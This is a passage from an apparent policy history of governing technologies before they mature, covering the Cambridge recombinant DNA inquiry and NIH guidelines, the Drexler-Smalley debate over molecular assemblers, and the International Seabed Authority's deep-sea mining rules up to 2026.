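### Cambridge holds its own inquiry

On the evening the NIH announced its guidelines in June 1976, Mayor Alfred Vellucci of Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, held a public hearing on the research. "No one person or group has a monopoly on the interests at stake," he said, according to *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* in Issues in Science and Technology. The city council called for a six-month moratorium on all P3 and P4 work and appointed a review board. Its members included a nurse, a social worker,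 an engineer and a former mayor who owned a heating oil business. None of them knew anything about recombinant DNA when they started, Talbot reports.

Some of the objections were practical. In a debate that October, printed in The Harvard Crimson's *Should Recombinant DNA Work End?* (1976), a Harvard biologist pointed out that every level of containment required insect control, and that the biologist's own 50-year-old building was "absolutely infested with little red Egyptian ants". Someone would have to check that laboratories met the containment rules.

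After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended in January 1977 that the work go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few additions, and the council agreed in February. The city set up its own biohazards committee and inspected laboratories. Other towns, including Princeton and Berkeley, made their own rules. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry, so strict local oversight evidently didn't drive the work away, though the city's universities would have attracted companies in any case.

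### Testing the fear

The Berg letter had asked for experiments on the hazards, and the first question was whether K-12 could live in people. Anderson and another British scientist, William Smith, had already given volunteers K-12 to swallow, and they told the Asilomar conference that the bacterium was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. In June 1977 specialists in gut infections met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that K-12 was harmless and that adding a piece of foreign DNA could not make it cause disease.

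Polyoma is a virus that causes cancer in mice and has never been implicated in human disease. Researchers at the NIH planned to grow its DNA in weakened *E. coli*, give the bacteria to mice, and see whether the mice caught the virus. This was the second type of experiment the letter had asked everyone to defer, but the researchers would do it in a P4 laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland.

In May 1977 a lawsuit on behalf of a child who lived nearby asked a federal court to stop the experiment. The two sides agreed to wait for an environmental impact statement. In *Mack v. Califano*, Smith (1978) then let the work proceed, because the bacteria were unlikely to escape and would die if they did. By then the experiment had been delayed for months, partly because of the fear it was meant to check. In his memoir, Fredrickson complained that the Asilomar restrictions had "paradoxically hobbled" the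 effort to find out what the risks were.

For comparison, the researchers also gave animals the virus's bare DNA. *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979) reports that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient at infecting mice than the whole virus. Injecting a thousandth of a microgram or less was still enough to infect a mouse, but mice that ate at least a thousand times as much did not become infected. In the main tests, bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA infected no mice, whether swallowed or injected. Injected material with two copies joined end to end did infect some animals, though much less readily than the virus itself.

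The historian Susan Wright thinks the scientists rigged the test. Grist reports that she found a transcript of a planning meeting at which one participant called the choice of bacteria "molecular politics, not molecular biology". Another conceded that using known germs would make more scientific sense but would be a political mistake. Wright also says that some of the test animals developed tumours and that the NIH played this down. The remarks are embarrassing, but a weakened strain was a sensible choice for testing whether the permitted work was safe, since the rules required such strains. The test could not show what would happen with a hardier gut bacterium, so it was better evidence for relaxing the rules on K-12 than for dropping them altogether.

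The NIH began to relax the rules in December 1978, moving most experiments to lower levels of containment and exempting the least worrying ones. It also enlarged its committee from the original 14 scientists to 25 voting members. At least six of them had knowledge of fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment. Each university's safety committee had to include two outsiders. From then on anyone could propose a change, and the NIH revised the guidelines about every three months. By about 1982 local institutions handled most of the remaining oversight.

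### Why scientists complied

In 1974 only a small number of laboratories could do this work, and the letter mentions "several groups" with plans. By 1983 thousands were using the technique. Cohen and Boyer, who had developed it, signed the letter. Cohen had threatened to write a separate one after hearing that the committee included no plasmid experts, so Berg invited him to join. Szilard never managed to bring in Joliot-Curie in this way. The Academy's president also insisted that the letter should not look like a private message from a few scientists, which is roughly how Szilard's proposal had looked in Paris.

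The NIH and the National Science Foundation also paid for most American research on recombinant DNA, so a scientist who broke the rules could lose a grant. The French government imposed a similar moratorium through its own grant reviews. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California used recombinant DNA without permission to try to treat two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy. Even though the treatments took place abroad, the NIH reduced his existing grants and limited his chance of getting new ones for three years.

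Relying on goodwill alone worked less well. Before the Berg letter, an NIH virologist named Andrew Lewis had shared some hybrid viruses only with scientists who signed an agreement to take precautions, and some of them broke it. There were lapses even under the guidelines. Early in 1977, a researcher in San Francisco copied the rat insulin gene using a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. He destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified plasmid that was less safe than the first.

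It probably mattered just as much that scientists could expect to return to work. The letter left most research alone and announced a meeting within months, and the meeting gave them a way to resume the rest. They badly wanted to. Wallace Rowe, who sat on the NIH committee and worked on the polyoma tests, described what the technique meant to young geneticists: "You're dead if you don't do it." The Harvard Crimson's *Gene Envy* (1977) quotes the remark to show how much researchers stood to lose from restrictions. Having so much to lose made them eager to keep the rules light, but it also gave them a reason to obey rules that let them continue.

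### Scientists regulating themselves

Critics complained that scientists set the agenda at Asilomar, and they were largely right. Nine biologists from Science for the People, a radical science group, sent the conference an open letter doubting that their profession was "capable of wisely regulating this development alone" and asking for the moratorium to be extended until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter. Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts* later argued that researchers who gain publications and posts from a discovery may weigh its risks differently from most working people. According to The Harvard Crimson, junior staff at Harvard risked their careers if they objected to senior colleagues' research.

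Issues in Science and Technology argues that scientists' self-policing was only a small part of how the United States governed recombinant DNA. Cambridge and other towns made their own decisions, and outsiders eventually joined the NIH committee. This is true, but most of the outside involvement came after scientists had framed the problem as one of laboratory safety.

The conference also had too few scientists who had handled dangerous germs, which led Anderson to call the participants "a bunch of innocents abroad". When he asked members of one working group to raise their hands if they had such experience, they had to admit they had too little. This inexperience may have done more practical harm than the lack of public members. Specialists in gut infections largely settled the question of K-12 at Falmouth in 1977, and some of their evidence had been available two years earlier. The working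 group had made similar calculations at Asilomar, but the debate moved too fast for people to take them in.

The summary statement deals only with accidents. It does not discuss whether a government might make weapons with the technique, or whether anyone should alter human genes. Leaving these subjects out probably made agreement possible in three and a half days. The NIH committee later took up human genes, and in 1985 it finished guidelines for reviewing gene therapy, five years before the first authorised transfer of genes into a patient. The omission of weapons is harder to defend, because matching containment to the risk of an accident does nothing to stop someone who wants to release a germ.

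The fears turned out to be exaggerated. Talbot reported in 1983 that scientists had made millions of altered bacterial lines without any demonstrated harm. By early 1979 Singer, one of the first to call for caution, was complaining that the rules weren't loosening fast enough, and some of Asilomar's organisers later wanted to make them voluntary. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) recounts that Berg did not want to answer when asked whether he regretted raising the alarm. Even so, scientists thought well enough of the conference to meet at Asilomar again in 2025 for its fiftieth anniversary.

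But nobody knew in 1974 that the fears were exaggerated, and a pause is easier to justify when it is short and people use it to learn something. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on the NIH committee, estimates in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that Asilomar and the committee together delayed the research by two or three years at most. That was a modest delay for checking whether a new kind of organism could spread, though it still mattered to a field that was about to produce human insulin. Some of the delay was avoidable. Walters points out that the 1976 guidelines contained no clear procedure for revising them, so a proposal to relax a rule could look like an attempt to break it. The Falmouth specialists had reached their conclusion in June 1977, but the NIH did not issue looser rules until 18 months later.

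## Molecular nanotechnology: preparing for a danger that has not arrived

The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 already knew how to join DNA from different species, but molecular nanotechnology began with a machine that nobody knew how to build. K. Eric Drexler, then a research affiliate at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, described the machine in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He called it an assembler, and nobody has built one in the forty years since.

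An assembler would hold reactive molecules in exact positions so that they bonded where its designer wanted. By repeating this step many times, it could build a product with every atom in its planned place. In *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, Baum (2003) writes that Drexler expected assemblers to make almost anything without pollution, open up the solar system and give people something close to immortality.

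An assembler that could build almost anything could also build another assembler. The plan depended on this, because a single machine placing molecules one at a time would take far too long to make anything visible, while thirty doublings would turn it into a billion machines. But a machine that copies itself might be hard to stop. Drexler warned that such machines posed "basic threats to people and to life on Earth". He thought the technology was coming anyway and urged people to work out how to control it before it arrived.

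In the worst case, popularly called grey goo, a few stray assemblers take living things apart and use the material to make more assemblers until nothing is left. Philip Ball, in *Nanotechnology in fact and fiction*, cites an estimate that they could consume all life on Earth in three or four hours. To do that, machines with the mass of a bacterium would have to double in number about 100 times, or once every two minutes. *E. coli* takes about 20 minutes to double in ideal conditions. A swarm would also slow down as it grew, because the machines in the middle would have no fresh material within reach. The estimate therefore looks much too short, though a swarm that took months would still be a disaster.

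### Fingers, enzymes and water

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had won a Nobel prize for discovering hollow cages of carbon atoms, thought assemblers were impossible. Yet Drexler's book had drawn him into nanotechnology in 1991, and he had since campaigned for a national research programme. He worried that talk of dangers would reduce public support for the field.

In a 2001 article Smalley argued that an assembler would need fingers to control every atom near the reaction. He said these fingers, being made of atoms themselves, would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held. Drexler replied in an open letter that his designs had no such fingers. Like the enzymes in a cell, he wrote, an assembler would move whole molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours. *Chemical & Engineering News* printed this letter and three more on 1 December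 2003.

Smalley objected that the enzymes we know work in water, so a machine that relied on them could not make anything that is unstable in water. He thought that ruled out steel, silicon crystals and most other materials in modern technology. If Drexler meant enzyme-like chemistry without water, Smalley wanted to hear about it, because chemists had failed to find it for centuries.

Drexler's main technical point was that machines could control chemical reactions by positioning the molecules. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift through a liquid and collide at random, so chemists get the right product by choosing molecules that tend to react in the right way. In a factory of molecular machines, conveyors and arms would bring two reactive parts together at a chosen spot and keep everything else away, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. If two parts still gave the wrong product,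 the designer would try different ones. Drexler calculated that the machines could repeat a step about a million times a second with very few errors.

Smalley replied that positioning molecules isn't enough to control how they react. Many atoms move at once during a reaction, and the right product forms only if they all follow a particular path. An arm that pushes two molecules together controls only a few of these movements, so it will usually cause a reaction, but not the intended one. An enzyme succeeds because it surrounds the molecules with a large, carefully shaped group of atoms that guides them. Without that help, Smalley thought, the list of reactions that worked reliably would be "very, very short".

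The exchange settled nothing. Smalley and Drexler disagreed about how long that list was. Chemists could have investigated the question, but neither man offered an estimate. Smalley's dismissal was better than Rutherford's "moonshine" because he named a specific obstacle, but he didn't show that chemists could never get round it. The New Atlantis concluded in 2004 that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler, but that didn't show he was right. Drexler compared his work to the calculations about chain reactions before the Manhattan Project. The comparison is fair in a way he may not have intended, since Szilard, like Drexler, began without experiments.

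Both men were also thinking about research funding. Drexler wanted a large American programme and thought that failing to develop the technology would be unilateral disarmament. Smalley finished by describing essays that Houston-area schoolchildren had written for a talk of his, and told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." Nearly half of the 30 essays he read assumed that self-copying robots were possible, and most of the writers were deeply worried.

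### What the National Academies could not predict

Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review. That same week, Congress ordered a similar review in a law on nanotechnology research, but limited it to "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves without a machine to place them. The Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT* quotes an industry lobbyist's explanation that neither scientists nor Congress cared for "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions".

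The committee took up the wider question anyway in the National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter of a report for the National Academies. The narrow question was easy to answer, because manufacturers already made membranes and simple medical sensors by self-assembly. But simple self-assembly cannot correct mistakes, which limits how complicated the product can be. If a device has 10,000 parts and each has a one in a thousand chance of going wrong, only about one device in 22,000 will be perfect. Making complex products requires some way to constrain the parts or sort out the bad ones, as living cells do.

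The committee found that the theory behind Drexler's machines used accepted science, but that many of its key ideas had not been demonstrated. Researchers had used fine probes to carry out every step of a simple reaction and to put single phosphorus atoms at chosen places in silicon, but these experiments were slow and very difficult. The committee concluded that people could make calculations about the machines but could not reliably predict how fast, accurate and efficient they might be, or what range of reactions they might use. That last question was roughly the one Drexler and Smalley had been arguing about.

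The committee also pointed out that a computer model can show that a structure would be stable but not how to build it. It compared Drexler's work to the Russian engineer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on reaching space by rocket, published 54 years before Sputnik. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations and connect them to the theory. This was sensible advice, because both those who hoped for assemblers and those who feared them could have used the results to judge whether the machines were getting closer.

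### Rules for machines that nobody had built

Drexler had co-founded the Foresight Institute to prepare society for advanced technologies. In February 1999 the institute brought together a dozen people, including Drexler, to draft safety rules in Monterey, California, a few miles from Asilomar. The sixth version of the rules, *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006), cites the NIH's rules on recombinant DNA as a successful precedent.

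The main concern was the autonomous replicator, a device that carries both the machinery and the instructions to copy itself. The guidelines advise against any replicator that could evolve or use living things as raw material. Under the guidelines, any replicators that engineers do build should depend on coded instructions sent from outside, or on a substance that does not occur in nature. Requiring such a substance would work like the biological containment in the recombinant DNA rules.

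Foresight had no way to enforce its guidelines, whereas the NIH could take away a biologist's grant. It hoped that organisations would adopt them voluntarily, and later turned them into scorecards on which researchers, companies and governments could rate themselves from 0 to 5. Jacobstein admits that open discussion of long-term risks and regulation "made acceptance difficult". He also argues against a ban, because even one that was 99.99 per cent effective would leave the technology to whoever evaded it. The same objection would apply to almost any arms treaty, but it is stronger here because bomb-makers need scarce uranium or plutonium, while nanotechnologists would need mostly carbon.

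By then Drexler had changed his emphasis. In his 2003 letters he described factories without roaming, self-copying robots, and in 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued in a technical paper that such robots were unnecessary. Fixed machines could make small parts and pass them to larger machines, which would join them into larger parts, and so on up to a finished product. Jacobstein compared a machine taken out of this system to a light bulb out of its socket, because both would be inert. The factory could still make another factory, but it would not move around and do so by itself. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler complained that talk of runaway machines had hampered public debate and distracted people from strategic competition between countries.

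He had done as much as anyone to start that talk, but he was right that his new design made an accident much less likely. The design did less to prevent deliberate harm. Jacobstein acknowledges that terrorists could, with considerable difficulty, build replicators on purpose, and an ordinary nanofactory could make large quantities of cheap conventional weapons.

### From replicators to particles

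On 3 December 2003, two days after the Drexler-Smalley exchange came out, President Bush signed the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*. Ted Agres reported in *The Scientist* that it authorised nearly $3.7 billion over four years. According to *The New Atlantis*, politicians believed they were investing in Drexler's vision rather than in products such as stain-free trousers. If so, his ideas helped raise money for scientists who did not want to be associated with them.

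Congress also required research on the ethical, legal and environmental effects of nanotechnology, and wanted it integrated with the laboratory work "insofar as possible". This went further than the Human Genome Project, which had paid for research on social questions but gave it no way to influence scientific decisions. The act provided for citizens' panels and an American Nanotechnology Preparedness Center to identify problems early. It ordered a study of responsible development, covering self-replicating machines and their release into the environment. It also listed the use of nanotechnology to develop artificial intelligence "which exceeds human capacity" among the concerns to consider.

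The same act required officials to speed up commercial use. It authorised about $25 million for the Environmental Protection Agency, less than 1 per cent of the total, though other agencies could also pay for safety research.

In Britain, the science minister, Lord Sainsbury, had commissioned a study from the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering. A member of its working group wrote in Physics World that hardly a week went by without another scare story about nanotechnology. The resulting report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), drew attention to a smaller, more immediate problem, the health and environmental effects of nanoparticles. It called for immediate research and for rules to limit people's exposure.

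Nanoparticles are grains less than 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across, and companies were already selling them. People might inhale them or absorb them through the skin, and some might pass from the blood into the brain. A material can also behave differently at this size, so a safety test on the ordinary form may not be enough. Nobody knew how serious the danger was, but toxicologists could find out by testing real samples, which was impossible with assemblers. The scare stories may well have helped bring about the study, even though its most urgent advice was about something else.

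### Social scientists in the laboratory

Two years after the act, the National Science Foundation funded a Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University, which did much of the work that Congress had imagined for a preparedness centre. Its director was David Guston, whose definition of anticipatory governance appears at the start of this history. In 2002 he and Daniel Sarewitz had proposed real-time technology assessment, in which people would examine the choices in research while scientists were still making them. Earlier assessors had tried to give politicians forecasts of a technology's consequences, which the politicians often ignored.

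The centre's staff mapped who was doing which research, studied the values of scientists and the public, and organised discussions of possible futures. They then assessed whether anyone had learned from this work. Social scientists worked alongside nanoscientists and raised questions about their experiments, such as which of several molecules that could do the same job would do the least harm to the environment. A chemist can act on that question without knowing what nanotechnology will look like in 30 years.

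Building the necessary trust and working relationships took much of the first two years. In March 2008 the centre ran a month-long citizens' forum at six sites across the country. Participants were still optimistic about new technologies at the end, but they had more doubts about safety, fair access and the value of enhancing human abilities. The discussions changed participants' minds, but it is much harder to tell whether they also changed what laboratories went on to make.

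### If and then

In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) describes how an argument about an imagined technology starts with a harmless conditional and ends with a demand. *If* molecular manufacturing becomes possible within 20 to 50 years, *then* we must prepare for an age of abundance and reorganise the economy. The first half is only a possibility, but by the second half the speaker treats it as on its way, and anyone who declines to prepare seems irresponsible.

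Nordmann objects that this encourages credulity and wastes scarce ethical concern. While ethicists debated mind-reading machines, doctors were already using electrodes in the brain to change patients' moods. He contrasts this with global warming, where people first asked whether the trend was real and only then what to do about it. He also separates what the laws of nature allow from what engineers can build, much as the National Research Council had done with Drexler's models. He would ask why we should accept a particular promise now, rather than what the future will bring, and would look closely at the visions behind research that already has funding.

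Critics have answered Nordmann in several ways. The philosopher Rebecca Roache argued that if concern is scarce, people should direct it where it does the most good, which could mean preparing for an unlikely event if the harm would be great enough. Guston, whom Nordmann quotes in a later paper, warned that an "ethical ostrich" who ignores the future may help present injustices continue. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* argues that speculation can reveal values and questions that people would otherwise miss. Armin Grunwald takes a middle position, accepting speculation if people are clear about how little they know and don't mistake it for applied ethics.

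Roache's reply is the strongest in principle, but it requires at least a rough probability, and nobody had a good one for assemblers. Nordmann's problem is that he relies on a sense of what is credible. One of his examples of a bad argument was Nick Bostrom's suggestion in 2006 that intelligent machines might arrive within 50 years. This was close to a mere-possibility argument, but few people would now call the prospect incredible, while assemblers still look remote. In 2007, Nordmann's approach offered no way to distinguish the two without regular checks on technical progress.

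### What it cost and what it left

Preparing for grey goo itself took only some workshops, several drafts of voluntary rules and part of a scientific review, and nobody had to halt any research. The public quarrel may have done more harm. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, argue that it left a caricature of the field and wasted a chance for researchers to push together for responsible development. The evidence for this is mixed, because Congress passed its unusually broad provisions on social research in the middle of the quarrel. But the quarrel probably made assemblers a less respectable subject, and so made it harder to get funding for experiments that could have shown whether they were possible.

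Ethicists also spent effort on products that never came. *Nanoethics as a Discipline?*, published in The New Atlantis, points out that the founders of nanoethics had much less to study than those of bioethics, which began with long-standing medical practices.

The more useful institutions dealt with research that was already happening. Scientists could investigate nanoparticles, and the Arizona method could help a laboratory whatever it was making. The 2003 act is still law, and the U.S. Congress amended it in December 2022. But the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* notes that the act authorised spending for the agencies only to 2008. Nobody knows whether the Foresight guidelines would have worked, because no one has yet built a replicator that could test them.

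## Deep-sea mining: an international authority built before its industry

The International Seabed Authority, based in Kingston, Jamaica, has overseen deep-sea mining since 1994, but nobody yet mines the deep seabed commercially. Geneva Environment Network's *Deep-Sea Mining Governance and the Role of Geneva* describes the industry as still in its exploration phase. Governments that expected seabed mining gave a permanent organisation legal control over the minerals of about half the ocean floor, which went much further than the workshops and voluntary guidelines produced by people who worried about molecular assemblers.

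The main target of deep-sea mining is the manganese nodule, a lump often about the size of a potato that lies loose on the muddy seabed, usually four to six kilometres down. Nodules contain manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt. British scientists dredged them up in the 1870s, but for most of the next century nobody had a way to mine them.

### A forecast from Malta

On 1 November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, asked a General Assembly committee to consider international control of the deep seabed. According to the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967), he began by quoting an American congressman who had called the idea premature and asked "why the rush?" The congressman feared that new laws would discourage investment "even before capabilities and resources are developed".

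Pardo replied that mining was imminent. He took most of his figures from a 1965 book by John Mero, an American mining engineer. Mero calculated that Pacific nodules held enough nickel for 150,000 years and enough copper for 6,000 years at the 1960 rate of consumption, compared with 40 years' worth of copper in known reserves on land. A prototype submersible to rake up nodules at 4,000 metres was already under construction. Pardo also repeated an admiral's prediction that colonies of divers would be living nearly 500 metres down by 1975.

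The estimates were less reliable than they sounded. Pardo cited a range of 90 billion to 1,700 billion tons for the total weight of Pacific nodules. Mero estimated that they held 358 billion tons of manganese alone, four times the lowest estimate for all the nodules, so he must have worked from the upper part of the range. He put the cost of mining and processing a ton of nodules at about $28.50 and the value of its metal at $40 to $100. But an operation big enough to supply all the nickel America used would also produce three times as much manganese and twice as much cobalt as the country used. Pardo saw that this would push prices down, and he worried about countries that exported these metals. Lower prices would also have reduced the miners' profits.

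Pardo also argued that a state could legally acquire unclaimed land by occupying it, and that the law required less occupation for more remote land. He expected a scramble for the seabed worse than the colonial scramble for Africa, and he feared that the great powers would put nuclear missiles there. American offshore oil production had grown almost tenfold between 1947 and 1965, which gave him some evidence that people would exploit whatever they could reach.

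Governments responded quickly at first. In an introduction to Pardo's *The Common Heritage* (1975), Elisabeth Mann Borgese describes how the General Assembly set up a committee, called for a moratorium on seabed mining in 1969 and declared the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind in 1970. A 1971 treaty banned nuclear weapons from the seabed, which addressed much of Pardo's military concern. The mining rules took far longer. Negotiators finished the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1982, and it came into force in November 1994. Pardo had expected large-scale mining within a decade. If he had been right, mining would have started about 17 years before the Authority existed, even though people had called his warning premature.

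### The 1982 design

The Convention's mining rules fill Part XI and two long annexes. They apply to the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, known as the Area. No state or company may claim any of it. Mankind as a whole owns the rights to the minerals, and the Authority acts on its behalf. Odunton (2012), in *The United Nations Law of the Sea Convention at Thirty*, traces these rules to Pardo's speech. But other parts of the Convention gave coastal states the resources out to at least 200 nautical miles offshore. Those states therefore kept nearly all the oil and gas, which people already knew how to extract, and the Authority got mostly nodules.

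Every member has a vote in the Authority's Assembly, but a Council of 36 members approves contracts and drafts most of the rules. Developing countries had wanted the Authority to do all the mining, while industrial countries had wanted it only to license companies. The negotiators compromised on a parallel system, in which private and state companies would mine alongside the Enterprise, the Authority's own mining business.

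To get a contract, a company needed a member state to sponsor it. It then surveyed an area big enough for two mines, divided it into halves of equal estimated value, and gave the Authority all its data on both. The Authority chose one half to reserve for the Enterprise or for developing countries, and the company kept the other. The company had good reason to divide the area fairly because it didn't know which half it would get. The method works even if the Authority knows much less about mining than the company, as long as the company hands over all its data.

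Member states were to lend the Enterprise the money for its first mine or guarantee its loans. Companies had to sell it their technology on fair commercial terms if it couldn't buy something suitable elsewhere.

Finally, the Convention limited production, to protect countries that mined the same metals on land. The limit depended on the trend in world nickel consumption. Seabed miners could supply an amount equal to the growth in consumption over the five years before mining began, plus 60 per cent of any growth after that. If the world used a million tonnes of nickel a year and consumption grew by 3 per cent annually, the first five years of growth would allow about 159,000 tonnes. After five more years, the 60 per cent share would add about 111,000, for a ceiling of 270,000 tonnes, or a fifth of world consumption by then. Diplomats argued over this formula for years, but nobody has ever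 applied it.

### The redesign of 1994

The United States had passed its own seabed mining law in 1980, as a stopgap until a treaty came into force. In 1982 President Reagan refused to sign the Convention. He objected to the production limits, the compulsory sale of technology, and a clause that would eventually let three quarters of the members change the mining rules for everyone. Britain and West Germany also stayed out. The Americans thought that international ownership of the seabed would give away their lead, whereas in 1946 the Soviet Union had suspected that international ownership of uranium would preserve an American lead.

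Meanwhile, the industry did not develop. In 1978 a group of companies raised several hundred tonnes of nodules in a test, but metal prices then fell and mines on land stayed cheaper. The CIA had built the most famous mining ship of the 1970s, the *Glomar Explorer*, to lift a sunken Soviet submarine, and used mining as a cover story.

By 1990 the dispute over mining was keeping most rich countries out of the whole Convention, including its rules on shipping and fishing. The UN secretary-general started new talks, which ended in July 1994, a few months before the Convention came into force. The resulting agreement replaced the parts of the 1982 design that rich countries disliked most. The preamble in the Centre for International Law's *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI of UNCLOS* (1994) attributes the revisions to "political and economic changes, including market-oriented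 approaches".

| Term in the 1982 Convention | Change in the 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|
| States pay for the Enterprise's first mine | No duty to pay; the Enterprise must start with joint ventures |
| Companies must sell the Enterprise their technology | No compulsory sale; it buys on the open market or gets technology through joint ventures |
| Ceiling on production | No ceiling; trade rules limit subsidies instead |
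| Contractors pay $1 million a year from the start | No such fee during exploration |
| Three quarters of members can eventually rewrite the mining rules for all | This procedure no longer applies |
| Paired sites | Kept |

The Authority would also grow in stages. Until somebody was ready to mine, it would concentrate on exploration contracts, environmental rules and tracking metal markets and mining technology. Its ordinary staff would do the Enterprise's work. The Council would consider making the Enterprise independent only when it approved another miner's plan or received a proposal for a joint venture. Such a condition, set in advance to bring a rule or an institution into operation, is called a trigger. This trigger suited an industry that might be fifty years away, because members didn't have to pay for a mining company that had no mining to do.

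Developing countries made large formal concessions but lost no income, since nobody was mining, which probably made the redesign easier. Even so, negotiators needed four years of talks to correct a forecast that had failed by the mid-1980s. If the negotiators of 1982 had left the nickel formula to later regulations, members could have changed it without a new treaty.

Germany, Japan, France, China, Russia and Britain joined the Convention within about three years of the 1994 Agreement. The United States signed the Agreement, but the Senate has never voted on the Convention. In 2012, 34 senators declared their opposition, just enough to block ratification.

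### Exploration, and a code without an end

The Authority has been fairly productive at the stage before mining. Odunton reports that by 2012 it had signed 12 exploration contracts and adopted rules for exploring two kinds of deposit. By July 2026 it had issued 31 contracts, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). Most are for the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a stretch of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. In 2012 the Authority closed nine large areas there to mining, and it later closed four more. Contractors must study the life on their sites, and the Authority planned workshops to get them to identify animals in the same way, so that scientists could compare their results.

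A mined field won't recover on any human timescale, because a nodule grows by only a few millimetres in a million years. Pardo repeated Mero's claim that nodules form faster than the world uses some of their metals, which may be true of the ocean as a whole. Many deep-sea animals live on the nodules' hard surfaces, and mining would also stir up clouds of sediment. A science brief from the United Nations University warns of largely irreversible damage and recommends precaution, a full scientific assessment and a closer look at whether anyone needs the metals.

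The Authority began planning its mining code, the rules for commercial extraction, in 2011, but it still does not have one. Members have to decide how much environmental damage to allow and how to share the revenue, and they have very little experience of either.

The paired-site rule has given a Canadian firm, The Metals Company, access to seabed that was meant to be kept out of rich countries' hands. Nauru and Tonga, two small Pacific states, sponsored companies that won contracts for areas reserved for developing countries, and The Metals Company now owns both companies. Sponsorship may still bring the islands money they couldn't have earned otherwise.

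### Nauru starts the clock

The agreement annexed to the United Nations resolution of July 1994 contains a second trigger. If a state requests the code on behalf of a company that intends to apply for approval to mine, the Council must finish it within two years. If the Council misses that deadline, it must still consider the company's application and "provisionally approve" a plan under whatever rules exist. The clause was meant to stop opponents from blocking mining by never agreeing on rules.

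Nauru invoked the clause in mid-2021 for its company, Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI). The deadline passed in July 2023 without a code. Governments disagreed about whether the Council could still reject an application, but NORI did not submit one, so the question went untested. The clause's weakness is that one government can invoke it whenever a company considers itself ready, regardless of how much scientists have learned.

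The deadline also made opposition more urgent. The Center for Biological Diversity reports that more than 40 governments, including Brazil, Mexico and Britain, now support a moratorium until scientists know more about the risks. That is about a quarter of the membership. The Authority's 172 members still could not agree on the code by the end of their July 2026 meetings, according to wallstreetONLINE's *Staaten einigen sich nicht auf Regeln* (2026).

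### The United States goes around it

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up seabed mining under the 1980 law, including in international waters. The Metals Company applied for American permission within days. The Authority's Council then asked its expert commission to find out whether any contractors had broken their obligations (*Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

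In June 2026, NORI sued the Authority at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to stop it from cancelling NORI's exploration contract, which was due for renewal in July. Terra Daily's *Deep-sea mining firm TMC sues international regulator* reports that the company alleged a breach of due process. This case and a parallel one from the Tongan company were the first two contested cases to reach the tribunal's seabed chamber. On 18 July the chamber issued temporary orders but did not decide the main dispute. Later that month the Authority extended the contract, according to PINA's *Naoero backs fair seabed governance as ISA extends NORI exploration contract* (2026).

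The Metals Company's American application has moved faster than the mining code. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which handles these permits, published the application in August 2026, according to the company's *NOAA Publishes TMC USA's Consolidated Application for an Exploration License* (2026). In September conservation groups sued NOAA for certifying an exploration application from the company without releasing the supporting documents to the public, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). On 9 November the company said it expected NOAA to decide by mid-December on both an exploration licence and a permit to mine, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

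The United States also awarded its first exploration leases in its own federal waters that month, according to *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026). The Authority has no jurisdiction over those leases.

### What an early start can secure

Cost seems to have deterred mining companies more than the Authority did, although the congressman of 1967 might blame the Authority. American companies could apply for licences under their own country's law from 1980, and none of them mined either. This evidence isn't conclusive, because investors may have distrusted an American licence that most other countries wouldn't recognise. Lockheed Martin, which held American licences, later obtained contracts from the Authority through a British subsidiary.

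NORI's lawsuit supports the same conclusion. Its parent company went to court to keep a contract with the Authority even while seeking an American permit, so the contract must be worth something. By setting up the Authority early, governments established that a company wanting secure rights to the deep seabed would normally apply there. They can also use it to debate a moratorium before anyone has invested in a fleet of mining ships, and they have years of surveys to draw on. Governments would have found this much harder to arrange if mining had started in the 1970s.

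The 1994 redesign met most of the United States' objections and guaranteed it a seat on the Council, but the country still stayed out and is not bound by the Authority's rules. This is a discouraging precedent for an international authority on AI. The Authority can discipline its own contractors, but if it cancels their contracts, it loses what control it has over them.

*The plume carries no flag* (Mathlouthi, 2026) argues that the United States still has legal duties to prevent pollution and to assess environmental damage before mining starts, because customary law binds states whether or not they have joined the Convention. A mining licence covers a fixed area, but sediment from mining drifts out of it. Mathlouthi suggests that the Authority's Council ask the tribunal for an advisory opinion, which the Council could do without American consent. The article says the United States is already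 licensing commercial mining. That was not yet true in October, but the legal argument doesn't depend on it.

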